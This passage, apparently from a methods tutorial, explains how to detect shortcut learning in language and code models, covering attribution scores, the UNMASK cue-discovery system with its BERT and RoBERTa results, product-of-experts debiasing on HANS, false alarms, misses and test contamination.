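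Testing a model on 200 functions with each of five prompts gives 1,000 answers, but they aren't independent, because a function that is difficult with one prompt is likely to be difficult with another. Researchers can average the results for each function and then compare the 200 averages. They should also report how much the results vary between prompts, since a shortcut that appears under only one wording is a narrower finding.

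### Word-attribution scores

Attribution methods give each word in an input a score for its influence on the output. A simple version deletes one word at a time and records how much the model's confidence falls. If deleting "not" from a hypothesis greatly reduces the probability of "contradiction", "not" gets a high score. High-scoring words can suggest cues that nobody has listed.

The scores can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues point out that interpretation methods can never be completely faithful because they approximate a complex model with a simpler one, often a linear model that adds up separate contributions. The approximation may be worst on inputs where the complex model behaves strangely, which are often the ones researchers want to explain.

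Deleting words has further problems. If a hypothesis contains both "never" and "nothing", the model may still answer "contradiction" after losing either one, so both words would get low scores even though the model relies on negation. Scores for single words can also miss lexical overlap, which is a relation between two sentences. Finally, deleting a word can make the input ungrammatical, and the model may be reacting to that rather than to the missing word.

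A high attribution score for a word is a reason to test the model on minimal pairs that differ only in that word. The score alone, even if accurate, doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut, because a model may give weight to the name `compute_sum` and still follow the code when the name is wrong.

### Automatic discovery with UNMASK

*UNMASK* automates most of the procedure for text classifiers. Its developers gave GPT-4o batches of MNLI examples without labels and asked for surface patterns, each written as a line of Python that returns true or false. One of the resulting tests for word overlap, rearranged here for readability, is:

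```python
p, h = premise.split(), hypothesis.split()
len(set(p) & set(h)) / min(len(p), len(h)) > 0.5
```

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, which the system ran on 5,000 labelled examples. It kept the patterns that predicted a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, then selected ten based on how strongly they were associated with the label, how common they were and how often they predicted the label correctly.

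The next stage tests whether a trained model depends on each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python test confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without being told the intended answer. The system then measures

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

where the label is the one that the pattern predicts. A pattern passes if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically reliable.

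Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. Removing the overlap pattern above lowered the probability BERT assigned to "entailment" by 13 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability it assigned to "contradiction" by 8 points.

The pattern that failed for both models combines "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association with a label of the ten patterns, and the researchers cite it as evidence that a model need not use a strong correlation. But the test had only 27 edited examples, and the average fall of 7 points was almost as large as the one for negation. The researchers calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect that size, so it doesn't settle whether the models use the pattern.

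The edits are another source of uncertainty. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted NLI edits and found that 45 clearly kept the correct label. The other five shifted the meaning slightly, for example from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the correct answer, a model that responded properly could show an average fall of up to 10 points without using any shortcut. The shifts were subtle, so they probably contributed less than that, but the falls for the nine patterns BERT used were only 7 to 15 points. When an example contained several patterns, the edits also removed them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of each one.

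The researchers then used the patterns to repair the models. In one method, product of experts, a small model learns to predict labels from the patterns alone, and the main model trains in combination with it. The main model gains little from learning what the patterns already predict, so it has more reason to learn something else. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS items where the answer is "non-entailment", with the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds:

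| HANS items | Ordinary training (%) | Product of experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 54.3 ± 18.9 |
| Subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 15.3 ± 2.7 |
| Constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 29.0 ± 1.9 |

The gain on lexical overlap is large but varies greatly between seeds, and BERT still got most of the other misleading items wrong. RoBERTa scored 81% on the lexical overlap items with ordinary training, even though its overlap patterns had also passed the test for dependence. A model can therefore be influenced by a cue and still usually answer correctly when the cue points to the wrong answer.

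The rediscovery of word overlap is weak evidence that the system can find unknown cues, because the prompt to GPT-4o mentions word overlap as an example of something a pattern may compute, and GPT-4o's training data may include published research on MNLI. The system also can't find cues that don't fit in a line of code, such as topic or writing style. But a full run on MNLI costs only about $10, so researchers could use the system to suggest candidate cues and then test the important ones with hand-written pairs.

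### False alarms and misses

Four problems can make a model seem to use a shortcut when it does not:

- **Unnatural inputs.** Odd names or ungrammatical sentences can cause errors whatever they suggest. Asgari and colleagues recommend measuring how natural the transformed code is and how much of it still compiles.
- **Loss of needed information.** Renaming may remove the best evidence of what a function defined elsewhere does.
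- **Memorised originals.** Renaming may only prevent a model from recalling a published output, which is why the worked example uses newly written functions.
- **Broken transformations.** A faulty renaming can change what the program does, so that the model's "error" is correct. Spiess and colleagues ran each transformed program on the original input to confirm that the output was the same, while Shen and colleagues compared syntax trees, which also covers code that the chosen input doesn't reach.

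Edits to English text need human checks because English, unlike code, can't be run. In Srikanth and Rudinger's study, one researcher wrote each edit and another labelled it without seeing the original or intended label.

A test can also miss a real shortcut, most obviously because nobody thought to test for the cue. HANS, for example, can't detect reliance on negation in the hypothesis. Partial-input baselines and automatic discovery reduce this risk, but neither covers every cue. A test can also miss a shortcut because the sample is too small, as the 27 edited examples in *UNMASK* illustrate.

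A public test set also becomes less informative once developers train on it. HANS has been available since 2019, so a new model's high score could come from training on its templates, as the retrained BERT's perfect score may have. Asgari and colleagues suggest publishing hashes, which are short fingerprints of each test file, so that developers can check their training data for copies. This helps only if developers check, and it won't catch reworded copies. New items that use different constructions are a safer test.

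The table compares the main methods, including activation patching from the previous section:

| Method | Access needed | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cues | Labelled data | A cue predicts the label | Whether the model uses the cue |
| Partial-input baseline | Training data and a classifier to train | Part of the input is enough for many answers | Whether a model with the full input ignores the rest |
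| Contrast set | The model's answers and experts to write edits | The model misses changes that alter the correct answer | Which cue, if any, is responsible |
| Metamorphic test | The model's answers and a reliable transformation | An irrelevant change alters the answers | Why they change, and any errors that stay the same |
| Directional test | The model's answers and a predicted error for each item | Errors move towards the cue's answer | Whether other cues also matter |
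| Word attribution | Many queries, or the network's internals | Words that may influence the answer | Whether the scores are accurate and the influence is harmful |
| *UNMASK* | Labelled examples and the model's probabilities | Removing a pattern shifts the prediction | Side effects of the edits, and cues that code can't express |
| Activation patching | Internal activations | An activation affects the answer | The rest of the method the network uses |
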